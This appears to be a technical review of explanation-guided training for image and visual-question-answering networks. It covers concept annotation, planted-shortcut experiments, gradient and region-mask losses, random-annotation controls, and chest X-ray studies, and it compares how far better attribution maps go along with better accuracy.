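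Park's method instead learns which concepts tend to occur together. Birds with a black crown usually have a black throat as well, so a label for one is evidence about the other. In a test on everyday photographs, with concept labels from an automatic system, Park kept only 3% of the labels. Accuracy on the main task was 87.9%, about the same as the 87.7% with all of them, but this measure didn't show that the concepts had become less useful. When Park replaced 50 of the 143 predicted concepts with their correct values, accuracy rose to 89.9% in the model trained on all the labels but fell to 87.5% in the one trained on 3%.

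### One round in numbers

Suppose 60 photographs of one species have 120 significant activations, as two of the species in the naming study did. An annotator names 84 of them, which is 70% coverage. A small classifier trained on those 84 then proposes names for 20 of the remaining 36, and its confidence is too low to propose names for the other 16. The annotator accepts 12 of the 20 proposals, which brings the total to 96 named activations, or 80% coverage. Accepting all 20 without review would have raised coverage to 87%, but would have included eight names that the annotator considers wrong.

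Twelve acceptances may be too many to expect, because most of the leftover maps in the naming study were hard for everyone to name. People may also accept a suggested name they would never have thought of on their own.

So far nobody has retrained anything except the small classifier that proposes names. The 80% describes the 120 activations of the original system, so it no longer applies once step 5 changes that system. Each X-feature then has a new value for each photograph, and the set of significant activations changes. An X-feature that marked the eye may now mark the beak. This happens even if only the module changes, because the names label the module's activations.

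Measurements on a language model give some idea of how many names might stop applying after retraining. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) examined a large set of units in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the word or word fragment most strongly associated with each unit stayed the same for 75.4% of them after the further training that turned the model into an assistant. At that rate, about 72 of the 96 names would still apply, covering 60% of the original 120 activations. The rate for bird photographs could be quite different, and would depend on how much retraining changed the weights.

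Some lost names might be recoverable. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) compares the pictures that most strongly activate a concept unit before and after a network trains on a new task. It first corrects for any overall shift in the network's activations, because a concept may have moved without disappearing. If the pictures still differ greatly, the network has either lost the information or changed it too much for the concept to be recovered. A similar comparison in step 7 could help annotators decide which old names to check first.

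People have to look at the new maps to measure the new coverage. For example, if the annotator can name 75 of the retrained system's 100 significant activations without suggestions, coverage is now 75%. This should be compared with the original 70%, because the 80% included suggested names that the annotator had only accepted. Both figures should also come from photographs that weren't used in the retraining.

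### Costs and choices

Annotation can take a lot of work. For *TCNL*, a method that trains separate parts of a network on separate concepts, Wang and Zhu (2022) recruited 79 people to choose the concepts for two tasks. The mammal recognition task used head, torso, leg and shape. Its 2,500 pictures needed 10,000 concept images, and people had to mark all but the shape images pixel by pixel. Typing names under groups of maps takes much less work, but the 2018 interface did not reduce the number of maps people had to look at. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues suggested active learning, in which the system chooses the examples most useful to label.

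Which examples people label can matter as much as how many. With a tenth of the concept labels scattered across all the pictures, one of Park's comparison models, a plain concept bottleneck, reached 60.3% accuracy on a task with 100 classes. With complete labels for a tenth of the pictures and none for the rest, it reached 53.7%. This favours asking people for a few names on each of many pictures. Annotating only rare classes also saves time, but in Tao and Shokri's experiment it improved accuracy less than annotating every example. They trained on 50 drawings of triangles, five in the rarer class, and tested whether the rule carried over to a new shape. Accuracy was 57% with no explanations, 62% with explanations for the five rare drawings and 80% with explanations for all 50.

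Someone also has to settle disagreements over names. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy attribute labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". This removes many mistakes, but it also gives the label to crows whose wings are out of sight. All birds of a species then have identical labels, so the labels don't distinguish between photographs of the same species. Voting between annotators on each activation would avoid this, but several people would have to name the same maps.

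If λ is too small, the units stop matching their names. In Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray task, a joint model with λ at 0.01 had concepts so poorly aligned that replacing its concept predictions with the correct values made its grades slightly less accurate. Koh and colleagues used 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same two values and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on them.

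A larger λ doesn't necessarily produce better concepts either. When Park raised it from 0.3 to 3 on the everyday photographs, accuracy on the main task fell from 74.2% to 69.3%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 86.4%. A project that reported results for only one value of λ could make retraining on names look harmless or damaging, depending on the value it picked.

Even a well-chosen λ controls only how closely the features match the names. When Wang and Zhu asked people how important each concept was for recognising a mammal, the head came first with 44% of the total, and shape had 18%. In a network trained on the same concepts, shape came first with 33% and the head had 22%, as measured by how sensitive the answer was to each concept. Wang and Zhu attribute the difference to their loss, which trained the features to match the concepts but trained the final classifier only to give correct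 answers.

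## Does guided training stop a network from using a planted shortcut?

Researchers can plant a shortcut to test whether training on names or region masks changes what a network relies on. They train the network on pictures containing an added cue that gives away the answer, then test it on pictures where the cue is random. A large drop in accuracy means the network relied on the cue. Explanation-guided training, which uses correct answers and human annotations of the reasons for them, works to the extent that it prevents this drop.

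### Grey squares on handwritten digits

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, planted a shortcut in a standard collection of handwritten digits by putting a small grey square in a random corner of every picture. In the training pictures, the square's brightness fell in steps of 25, from 255 for a 0 to 30 for a 9. In the test pictures, the brightness was random. A small network trained on ordinary digits got 96% of the test pictures right. The same kind of network trained on pictures with squares got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures.

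Their remedy was to mark the squares as irrelevant and penalise the network's input gradient there. The input gradient has one value per pixel, which measures how quickly the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training then minimised this total:

error in the answers + λ × sum of squared gradients at the marked pixels + penalty on large weights

A marked pixel with a gradient of 0.3 adds 0.09λ to the total, while an unmarked pixel adds nothing, whatever its gradient. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients at irrelevant pixels rather than enlarge those at relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large those should be.

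With the squares marked, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits. The penalty also worked on a table that combined flower measurements with breast tumour measurements, so that either set could predict the class. Ordinary networks averaged 92% accuracy, but only 81% when the flower measurements were missing from the test data. Networks trained with a penalty on the flower measurements were almost equally accurate with and without them.

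The method can work when only some examples are annotated. In a toy problem with two rules that both gave the right answer, networks consistently learned the same one. Penalising their use of that rule on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, made them switch to the other rule. Fifty examples were enough if every training step included some of them.

Choosing λ is harder because the held-out pictures contain the same shortcut, so a network that uses it scores well on them. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the error in the answers and the gradient penalty are about the same size.

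### What a small gradient can miss

Later groups repeated the test with other networks and mostly confirmed the result. The penalty raised accuracy from 60% to 99% in *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) and from 79% to 99% in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023). In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025), it raised accuracy from 64% to only 92%.

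A small gradient shows only that slight changes to a pixel make little difference. The grey squares have ten levels of brightness in training, so a network's output could be flat at each level and change steeply in between. The gradient at the square and the penalty would then be zero in every training picture, but the network would still be using the square to identify the digit.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar failure with points on a plane, where only the horizontal position should have mattered. After training with the gradient penalty, the network was insensitive to small vertical movements at every training point, but its boundary between the classes still curved with height. Strongly smoothing the whole network straightened the boundary, but smoothing can also stop a network from learning the features it needs.

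Heo and colleagues then made the digit test harder by filling half of each picture with the decoy and swapping the two halves at random. Accuracy was 15% without guidance and 73% with the gradient penalty. Training the network to answer correctly even when the marked pixels varied gave about 68%, and combining the two methods gave 97%.

The gradients suggest why the combination worked so well. The penalty made the network barely sensitive to the decoy, but it also made the network less sensitive to the digit, so sensitivity to the decoy was still 26% of sensitivity to the digit. Training with varied pixels reduced that ratio to 5% but left the network much more sensitive to the decoy in absolute terms than the penalty did.

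Ghitu and colleagues apply the gradient penalty to the largest gradient near each training picture, varying only the marked pixels. A staircase-shaped function, flat at the training pictures but steep nearby, is still penalised if its steep parts lie within the range searched. Their most successful version, which uses an upper bound on that gradient, raised accuracy on the grey-square digits from 92% to 97%.

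### Clothes on photographs

Grey squares are a fairly easy shortcut to remove because, as Rieger and colleagues point out, they are always in a corner and separate from the digit. In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues compared guidance methods on a wider range of shortcuts. They pasted pictures of clothing from ten classes onto photographs, varying the size, angle and position of each item. Since they had built the pictures themselves, they had a region mask for every item. They planted one of three shortcuts:

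- a coloured patch in the upper-left corner, similar to the markers in some medical images
- a background that goes with the class, so that boots, for example, mostly appear in front of ships
- a colour cast over the whole picture, similar to the differences between images from different hospitals

The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures, compared with 10% by chance. Each version of the data had 20,000 training pictures and two test sets of 5,000 pictures, one where the shortcut matched the class as often as in training and one where it was randomised. In the 95% version, a network that used only the shortcut would score about 95% on the first test set and 10% on the second.

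Dembinsky and colleagues trained ResNet18, a common image classifier, from scratch and also trained ViT-B/16, a transformer already trained on a large collection of photographs. The transformer relied less on the shortcuts to begin with and had less room to improve, but its results for accuracy and the maps followed the same pattern. The details below are for ResNet18.

### Four ways to use a region mask

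Dembinsky and colleagues tested four explanation losses, which they adapted from *VisFIS* by Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022).

| Loss | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | −log(probability of the correct class when only the object is visible) | Recognise the object with everything else blanked out |
| Uncertainty | sum over the ten classes of p × log(10p), where p is the class's probability when the object is covered | Don't favour any class when the object is hidden |
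| Invariance | sum of the attribution map outside the region mask | Keep the map off the background |
| Alignment | 1 − cosine similarity between the map and the region mask | Make the map match the object's shape |

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the pictures the network trains on. Invariance and alignment instead constrain the attribution map, which here is the size of the input gradient at each pixel, rescaled so that the map sums to 1.

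If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 when only the object is visible, the sufficiency loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. When the object is covered, the uncertainty loss is 0 if the network gives each class a 10% chance and 2.30 if it is certain of one class.

A picture split into four equal parts, with the object in the first two and a patch in the third, can illustrate the map losses. A map with values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 has an invariance loss of 0.6 and an alignment loss of 0.51. If training changes the map to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the losses fall to 0.2 and 0.03. A map with values of 1, 0, 0 and 0 has an invariance loss of 0 but an alignment loss of 0.29, because it misses half of the object.

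Rescaling the map creates a loophole that the 2017 penalty didn't have. If the gradient is 2 at the patch and 2 at the object, the patch gets half of the map. If training then raises the gradient at the object to 8, the patch's share falls to 20%, even though a small change to the patch affects the output as much as before.

### Accuracy when the shortcut is random

For each loss, Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks with five values of λ and reported the one that gave the best accuracy on the randomised test. This makes the results somewhat optimistic, because people who don't know about a shortcut have no randomised test for choosing λ.

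The unguided networks used the shortcuts. As the shortcuts got stronger, accuracy rose on the matching test and fell on the randomised one, most of all for patches and colour casts.

Changing the inputs raised accuracy on the randomised test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 points for constraining the map. Most of the improvement came from the sufficiency loss, which worked best on corner patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. The uncertainty loss rarely improved accuracy. No loss helped much when the shortcut was weak or absent, because there was little to correct.

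Sufficiency probably has its advantage because the pictures that show only the object don't contain the patch, so the network can't reduce its error on them by learning what the patch means. With the map constraints, the patch stays in every training picture and still predicts the answer.

Accuracy on the matching test often stayed flat or fell. This doesn't necessarily mean that guidance failed, because using the shortcut still helps on that test. But a team with only that kind of test data could easily conclude that guidance had damaged its network.

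Combining all four losses improved some of the patch results, but it often lost more accuracy on the matching test and didn't consistently keep the best gains from the individual losses. Dembinsky and colleagues reused the λ values they had chosen for each loss separately, so better tuning might improve the combination.

Adding corrected examples to the training set doesn't always work better than constraining the map with the gradient penalty. On the grey-square digits, Friedrich and colleagues got 98.9% accuracy with corrected examples and 98.8% with the penalty. On pictures of clothing with the same kind of squares, accuracy was 58.3% without guidance, 87.7% with corrected examples and 89.4% with the penalty.

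The penalty may have been stronger in those experiments. In the 2026 study by Dembinsky and colleagues, the invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the error in the answers, and λ never exceeded 1, although Ross and colleagues had recommended keeping the two terms at similar sizes. Dembinsky and colleagues defend their range because small values of λ already shifted the maps and larger ones had little further effect. That is a good reason to think the maps had stopped changing, but a stronger penalty might still have changed the network's answers.

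### Testing the object and the shortcut separately

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures that contained only the object or only the shortcut. They subtracted shortcut-only accuracy from object-only accuracy to measure which one the network relied on more. For example, a network that gets 50% of the object-only pictures right and 90% of the shortcut-only ones scores −40 points. If guidance changes these figures to 65% and 70%, the score improves to −5, but the network still does better with the shortcut alone.

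Networks trained without guidance on pictures with corner patches did better on the patch alone than on the clothes alone, even when the patch matched the class in only half of the training pictures. For backgrounds and colour casts, this happened mainly at the highest strength.

Sufficiency again shifted the network towards the object most reliably. Invariance and alignment had smaller and less consistent effects. Uncertainty sometimes reduced accuracy on shortcut-only pictures, but often reduced it on object-only pictures too, so the network was not clearly relying more on the clothes.

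The object-only test probably overstates the benefit of sufficiency. Its pictures show an item of clothing on a plain background of average colour, just like the extra training pictures for sufficiency. Some of the higher accuracy may therefore come from having trained on pictures in the same format. The randomised test doesn't have this problem, since its pictures have ordinary photographic backgrounds, and sufficiency did best there as well.

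### Why colour casts resist correction

All of the losses did less to stop the network from using colour casts, because a region mask can't separate the object from a tint that covers the whole picture. If the cast makes most boots reddish, a boot on a blank background is still reddish, so the sufficiency loss trains the network on pictures that still contain the shortcut.

The map constraints have the same problem. A network can use the tint of the boot's own pixels and ignore the boot's shape. The attribution map would then fall entirely on the boot and the invariance loss would be zero, even though the answer depended only on colour. Invariance and alignment came closer to sufficiency on colour casts than on other shortcuts, but their gains were small and inconsistent.

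Rieger and colleagues found a more extreme case in 2019. They gave each digit its own colour in the training pictures and inverted the colours in the test pictures. An unguided network got 0.2% right, below the 10% expected from guessing, because it relied on colours that now matched the wrong digits. The gradient penalty from 2017 left accuracy at 0.2%.

Their own method reached 31% by penalising the contributions of single pixels. A single pixel has a colour but no shape, so the penalty pushes the network towards patterns that involve several pixels. The method depends on knowing that colour is the shortcut, and 31% is still poor for digits that are easy to recognise by shape.

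### Where the attribution maps fall

Constraining the map improved the maps much more than it improved accuracy. Dembinsky and colleagues measured the share of each map that fell on the object. Invariance and alignment raised this share by up to 14 percentage points on average, while sufficiency raised it less. A team that judged the methods by the maps alone would choose the ones that did less to stop the network from using the shortcut.

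The improvement also depended on how the researchers made the map. It was clearest for three methods based on gradients, like the map used in training. It was weaker for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide whole regions of a picture and measure how the prediction changes. The two kinds of map can disagree when a network's output changes in steps. The gradient at a patch may then be zero, so the patch doesn't show up in the gradient map, but hiding it can still change the prediction and make it stand out in the other maps.

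Friedrich and colleagues saw the same pattern on the grey-square digits. After training with the gradient penalty, the share of the square that a gradient map highlighted fell from 23% to 0%, but the share that LIME highlighted fell only from 60% to 32%. They take this as a sign that the network still relied on the squares. But the network was as accurate as one that had never seen the squares, so either the remaining reliance must have been too weak to affect accuracy, or LIME was partly wrong. Penalising three kinds of explanation at once reduced the LIME figure only to 28% and did not improve accuracy.

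A text classifier's maps can also improve without much change in its behaviour. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) describes how training can reduce a loss on the top layer's attention (the weights it gives to different words) without much evidence that the classifier relies more on the intended words.

### Faithfulness when pixels disappear

To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues replaced pixels with an average value, 5% at a time, and checked whether the network kept its original answer. They did this once in order from most to least important according to the map, and once in the opposite order. If the map is faithful, the answer should change early when the important pixels go first and late when the unimportant ones do. The score is:

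sum over steps i of (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) ÷ n)³

Mᵢ is 1 if the answer is unchanged after step i when the most important pixels are replaced first, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is defined the same way, but with the least important pixels replaced first. With n = 20 steps, the weight falls from 1 at the first step to 0.125 at the eleventh. For LIME and SHAP, each step replaced a larger region instead of 5% of the pixels.

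Guidance didn't reliably improve this score. The invariance and alignment losses raised it for some gradient maps, while the sufficiency loss often lowered it. With backgrounds at 95% strength, sufficiency made the network more accurate on the randomised test and more reliant on the clothes, but the score fell for all six explanation methods. The transformer's scores improved more often, especially where they had started low, but no loss was consistently best.

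With the corner patch at 95% strength, some results suggested that training ResNet18 with all four losses had worked. Accuracy rose on the randomised test and on object-only pictures, and fell on patch-only ones. The maps also moved substantially towards the clothes. But the faithfulness score fell across the explanation methods. This is the case mentioned earlier, in which the maps appeared to change more than the network's behaviour did.

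Some of the drop may instead come from the way the score works. A patch is small, so if a network relies on it and the map marks it, the first few steps can remove all of the network's evidence, which gives a high score. An item of clothing covers more pixels, and a boot is often still recognisable when part of it is missing. A network that had completely switched from the patch to the boot could therefore get a lower score even with an accurate map. Erasing only the patch from ordinary test pictures and counting how often the answer changed would help to separate these explanations.

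### From region masks to names

The 2026 experiments make guidance easier in some ways. Each set of pictures has at most one planted shortcut, and the region masks come from how the pictures were constructed, so they are more precise than most people's outlines would be. The map constraints used only one kind of map in training, the input gradient, and Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that another kind might change the balance between better maps and better behaviour.

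The results apply only indirectly to retraining a network on names for its activations, because an annotator who names an activation "sleeve" hasn't judged whether the network should use sleeves.

Training activations to match their names resembles the map constraints, because the shortcut stays in the training pictures and unnamed activations can still carry it. The closest equivalent to sufficiency would be to blank out the unnamed activations and make the network answer from the named ones, much as a concept bottleneck does. The 2026 results give some reason to expect this to change behaviour more, but Dembinsky and colleagues didn't test it. It could also fail as sufficiency did with colour casts, if the activation named "sleeve" responds to the sleeve's tint as well as its shape.

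## Do the gains hold on real images, and do they come from the annotations?

With real photographs, researchers usually don't know exactly what the network should ignore, as they do in tests with planted shortcuts. Accuracy on real photographs can also rise after guided training for reasons unrelated to the annotations. Researchers in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures, have disputed whether the annotations caused the gains.

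### Training a model on where people looked

Models for this task often answer from the question alone. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "What colour are the bananas?" without using the picture. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this by changing which answers are common between training and test. For example, the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

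In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to break the habit with human attention data. The data came from an earlier project in which people saw a blurred picture with a question and sharpened parts of the picture until they could answer. The resulting maps cover 40,554 pairs of pictures and questions, about 6% of the full dataset.

The model divides each picture into boxes around likely objects, and their method, HINT, gives every box a human score:

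human score = average attention inside the box ÷ (average inside + average outside)

A box with an average of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside scores 0.75. The network's own score for the box comes from the gradient of the correct answer with respect to the box's features. Training penalises every pair of boxes that the two scores rank differently. Suppose the question is whether a batter hit the ball, and people looked more at the bat than at the crowd. If the network scores the bat 0.2 and the crowd 0.5, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss, whereas it would add nothing if the network scored the bat higher.

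Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.5% to 46.7%, and the network's scores moved closer to the human ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still a weak match.

The choice of map made a large difference. Many such models have built-in attention weights, which set how much each box contributes to a later layer. Training those weights to match the human scores left accuracy at 39.4%. A network can have human-like attention weights without using the picture in its later layers. When Selvaraju and colleagues hid boxes one at a time and measured how the answer changed, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

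In another test of HINT, on writing captions, people compared the maps from the HINT model and the original model for the same correct caption. They found the HINT model more reasonable in 50% of comparisons and the original in 33%. This is evidence that the HINT model's maps look more plausible to people, but it doesn't show why accuracy rose in question answering.

### The same gain from random regions

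*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the HINT experiment with deliberately bad annotations. One version reversed the human scores, so a box scored 0.9 got 0.1 and the network learned to rely on the parts people had ignored. Another gave every box a random score. A third drew new random scores on every pass through the training data, so the network had no consistent region to learn.

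| Annotations used with HINT | Accuracy on VQA-CP test | Accuracy on its training questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 84.0% |
| Human scores | 48.2% | 73.9% |
| Reversed human scores | 48.0% | 71.2% |
| Random scores, fixed | 48.1% | 72.0% |
| Random scores, redrawn each pass | 48.1% | 71.9% |

A related method gave the same pattern, with 49.1% for human annotations and 49.1% to 49.2% for the bad ones. The differences between versions were not statistically significant.

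The random control matters because guided training also gives the network extra training and an additional loss that competes with the loss for correct answers. Random annotations keep both changes but remove the information about where people looked. HINT gained 8.1 points here, and random scores produced 8.0 of them, which leaves 0.1 for the human data. The reversed scores are an even harder test, since they should have hurt a network whose improvement depended on using the right places.

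Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" among the training answers but less common in the test, so a model that just answers "no" less often will do better. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human scores and to 67.2% with reversed ones. On questions whose answers are neither yes-or-no nor numbers, accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 47.5% with human scores.

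They tested this explanation with a loss that uses no regions. It trains the network to give every possible answer a score of zero, alongside the usual loss for correct answers. This teaches the network nothing about images, but applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

The annotations did change the maps a little, but accuracy would have risen by the same amount without that change. The maps' rank correlation with the human scores was 0.01 for the original model, 0.10 after training on human scores and about 0.05 after training on random ones. Even after training on human scores, the most influential box was among the three most relevant for only 30% of the correct answers.

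HINT might still help when the answers have the same frequencies in training and testing. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a slight rise in accuracy on such data, from 62.9% to 63.4%. Shrestha and colleagues also saw small improvements when they continued training on all the questions, but accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% when they used only the annotated ones, as in their VQA-CP experiments.

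Some of the disappointing results may come from how the models receive pictures. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) point out that the features extracted from a picture often don't contain the object a question is about. Training a network to rely on the right box can't help if the box's features describe something else. They found these methods much more effective once this was corrected. Their *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) argues that models also exploit shortcuts in tests with shifted answers, which obscures how accuracy relates to use of the relevant regions. Both points are reasons to doubt that the 2020 result holds for every method, but neither explains why human and random scores produced equal gains.

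### A gain that random annotations didn't reproduce

Ying and colleagues ran the random control on their own method, VisFIS, which combines the four losses that Dembinsky and colleagues later adapted for clothing pictures. They used the same type of model as HINT and three datasets: computer-generated scenes with exact region masks, photographs with marked objects, and photographs from the human attention project. For each dataset they made a shifted test with a different mix of question types.

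| Training | Generated scenes | Photographs with marked objects | Photographs with human attention data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random parts hidden, no annotations | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random annotations | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

These are accuracies on the shifted tests. VisFIS improved all three, and the improvement disappeared with random annotations, so the human input contributed something. The gains on real photographs were modest, about two to three points over the best training without annotations.

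On the human attention data, HINT's loss did no better than ordinary training. This fits the earlier finding that most of HINT's gain came from yes-or-no questions, because Ying and colleagues left out yes-or-no and counting questions for this dataset.

Comparing human annotations with random ones can also overstate the benefit of the human ones. With random annotations, the sufficiency loss often trains the network to answer from a picture without the relevant object, which probably explains why accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. In the generated scenes, VisFIS beat its random version by 10.5 points but beat training with randomly hidden parts by only 4.7. The 4.7-point gain is a better estimate of what the annotations added, because hiding random parts while keeping the original answer is useful training even without annotations.

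Better agreement with human regions doesn't explain the gain either. In the generated scenes, the rank correlation between the network's maps and the human regions, multiplied by 100, was 28.8 after ordinary training and 22.7 after training with VisFIS, which produced the most accurate network. Using only the loss that aligns the maps raised the correlation to 37.2, but accuracy on the shifted test was 41.6%, below the 43.8% for VisFIS.

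Ying and colleagues then sorted about four million predictions by how faithful their maps were. They measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the parts a map marked as important and checking how the network's confidence changed. Among the most faithful maps, the most plausible accompanied correct answers about 90% of the time, and the least plausible about 12.5% of the time. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy.

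This makes sense if a faithful map shows what the network used, because using the right object usually leads to the right answer. An unfaithful map can highlight the right object by coincidence. The analysis finds only a correlation, though, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge may not be causal. Easy questions could produce both correct answers and tidy, faithful maps.

They also asked whether tests on ordinary data can predict which networks will stay accurate on shifted data. One test gives the network only the marked objects, much like the object-only pictures in the clothing study. Across many networks for the generated scenes, accuracy on this test had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy on shifted data. Plain accuracy on ordinary data had a correlation of 0.86, and adding the object-only test and two similar ones didn't improve the prediction. So a good score on object-only pictures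 doesn't reliably show that a network will do well on shifted ones.

### Chest X-rays with a reversed shortcut

Medical images are an obvious use for guidance, because doctors can mark the relevant area and hospitals differ in ways that a network can exploit. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, built two tasks with real chest X-rays. In the first, a network had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the healthy patients came from one source and 90% of the sick ones from the other, and the test reversed this relationship. In the second, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front.

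They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Overlap is the area shared by the brightest part of the map and the region mask, divided by the area covered by either.

| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
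| No guidance | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffle the pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Match activations for full and shuffled pictures | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Make full and shuffled pictures indistinguishable to a second network | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Penalise gradients of the difference in class scores | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalise gradients as Ross and colleagues did | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

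The unguided pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.20, meaning it usually ranked patients the wrong way round, because its shortcut now pointed to the opposite diagnosis. Matching activations raised the AUC to 0.68 but didn't improve the map. The method with the best overlap did no better than guessing. For enlarged hearts, two methods improved both AUC and overlap, but the method with the highest AUC had slightly worse overlap than the unguided network.

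A map can't reveal a shortcut that covers the whole picture, such as the colour casts in the planted tests or a difference in contrast between two hospitals' machines. Viviano and colleagues also suggest that a network can learn a pattern inside the mask and respond to similar patterns outside it. Its map would then look worse even though the network had learned something useful.

Guidance hurt performance when there was no shortcut to remove. On pneumonia data without the link to viewing direction, the unguided network reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for the network guided by matching activations. A hospital that doesn't know whether its data contain a shortcut could therefore lose accuracy by using the method that helped most when there was one.

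These experiments are somewhat artificial. The training sets had only about 5,500 and 2,700 pictures, and the shortcut reversed almost completely. The researchers also chose settings using validation data with the same reversal as the test data, which a hospital wouldn't have. The main comparisons didn't include random masks as a control. For enlarged hearts, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of every picture, so any gain came from a general rule about where to look, not from marking individual patients' images.

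### Newer studies with much better maps

Recent work on X-rays has moved the maps much further. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained four types of network to detect 14 abnormalities in 15,000 chest X-rays. One patient can have several abnormalities, so they made a separate map for each and compared it only with the boxes radiologists had drawn for that abnormality. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, which multiplies a late layer's activations by their average gradients and adds up the results.

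The loss is the share of the map's stronger values that falls outside the boxes. The map doesn't have to fill a box, because a rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue. The table gives the results with no guidance and with the strongest guidance. F1 combines missed findings and false alarms into one score, where 1 is best.

| Network | Share of the map inside the boxes | F1 over all findings |
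|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

Most of the shift happened with the weakest guidance. At a tenth of full strength, EfficientNet-B1 already had 55% of its map inside the boxes. Classification changed much less and got worse in one network. Faruqui and Dubey trained each configuration only once, so some small differences may be chance.

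The study used the same kind of map for training and evaluation, so the improvement partly measures how well training reduced its own loss. Faruqui and Dubey acknowledge that better alignment doesn't establish causal faithfulness. They didn't test on shifted data or use random boxes, so the study can't show whether the networks rely less on shortcuts or whether the boxes caused the gains in F1.

Their earlier study, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), has the same gaps, even though it trained 224 models. It compared ways of computing the map for seven diseases, with one disease per network. As guidance got stronger, median accuracy stayed about the same, but the mean fell slightly and the results varied more. Apart from accuracy, the study measured only how well the maps matched the radiologists' boxes. They call this "spatial faithfulness",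 but it is plausibility, because they didn't change the marked area to see whether the diagnosis depended on it.

With stronger guidance, a larger share of the maps' total also fell inside the boxes, but the maps reached fewer boxes. A doctor looking for every affected area might prefer weaker guidance, even though its maps score worse on concentration.

*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured more than map placement, but its method, ALIGN, uses no human annotations. A second network learns a mask for each picture. Its loss is low when the classifier is confident about the part the mask keeps and not about the part it hides. If those confidences are 0.9 and 0.2, they differ by 0.7, and the main loss is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. The classifier learns to match its map to the mask.

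They trained on one of four photograph collections and tested on each of the other three, which gives 12 combinations. ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in eight and less accurate in four, averaging 65.9% against 64.6% for ordinary training. The largest gain was 6.6 points and the largest loss was 7.6, both with the same test collection.

Hong and colleagues also checked faithfulness by keeping or removing the parts that the maps marked as important. On photographs from the same collection as the training data, ALIGN outperformed ordinary training on each check in seven of eight datasets.

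The closest thing to a meaningless annotation in their study was a mask based on each pixel's brightness. On one of the four collections, brightness masks gave 86.90% accuracy, compared with 86.91% for the learned masks. On the other three, they did worse than both the learned masks and training without map guidance. This suggests that a mask's content can matter, although Hong and colleagues compared them only on unshifted data. Learned masks also carry a risk that human masks don't, because if the classifier relies on the background, a mask that keeps the background will keep the classifier confident, and training could reinforce the shortcut.

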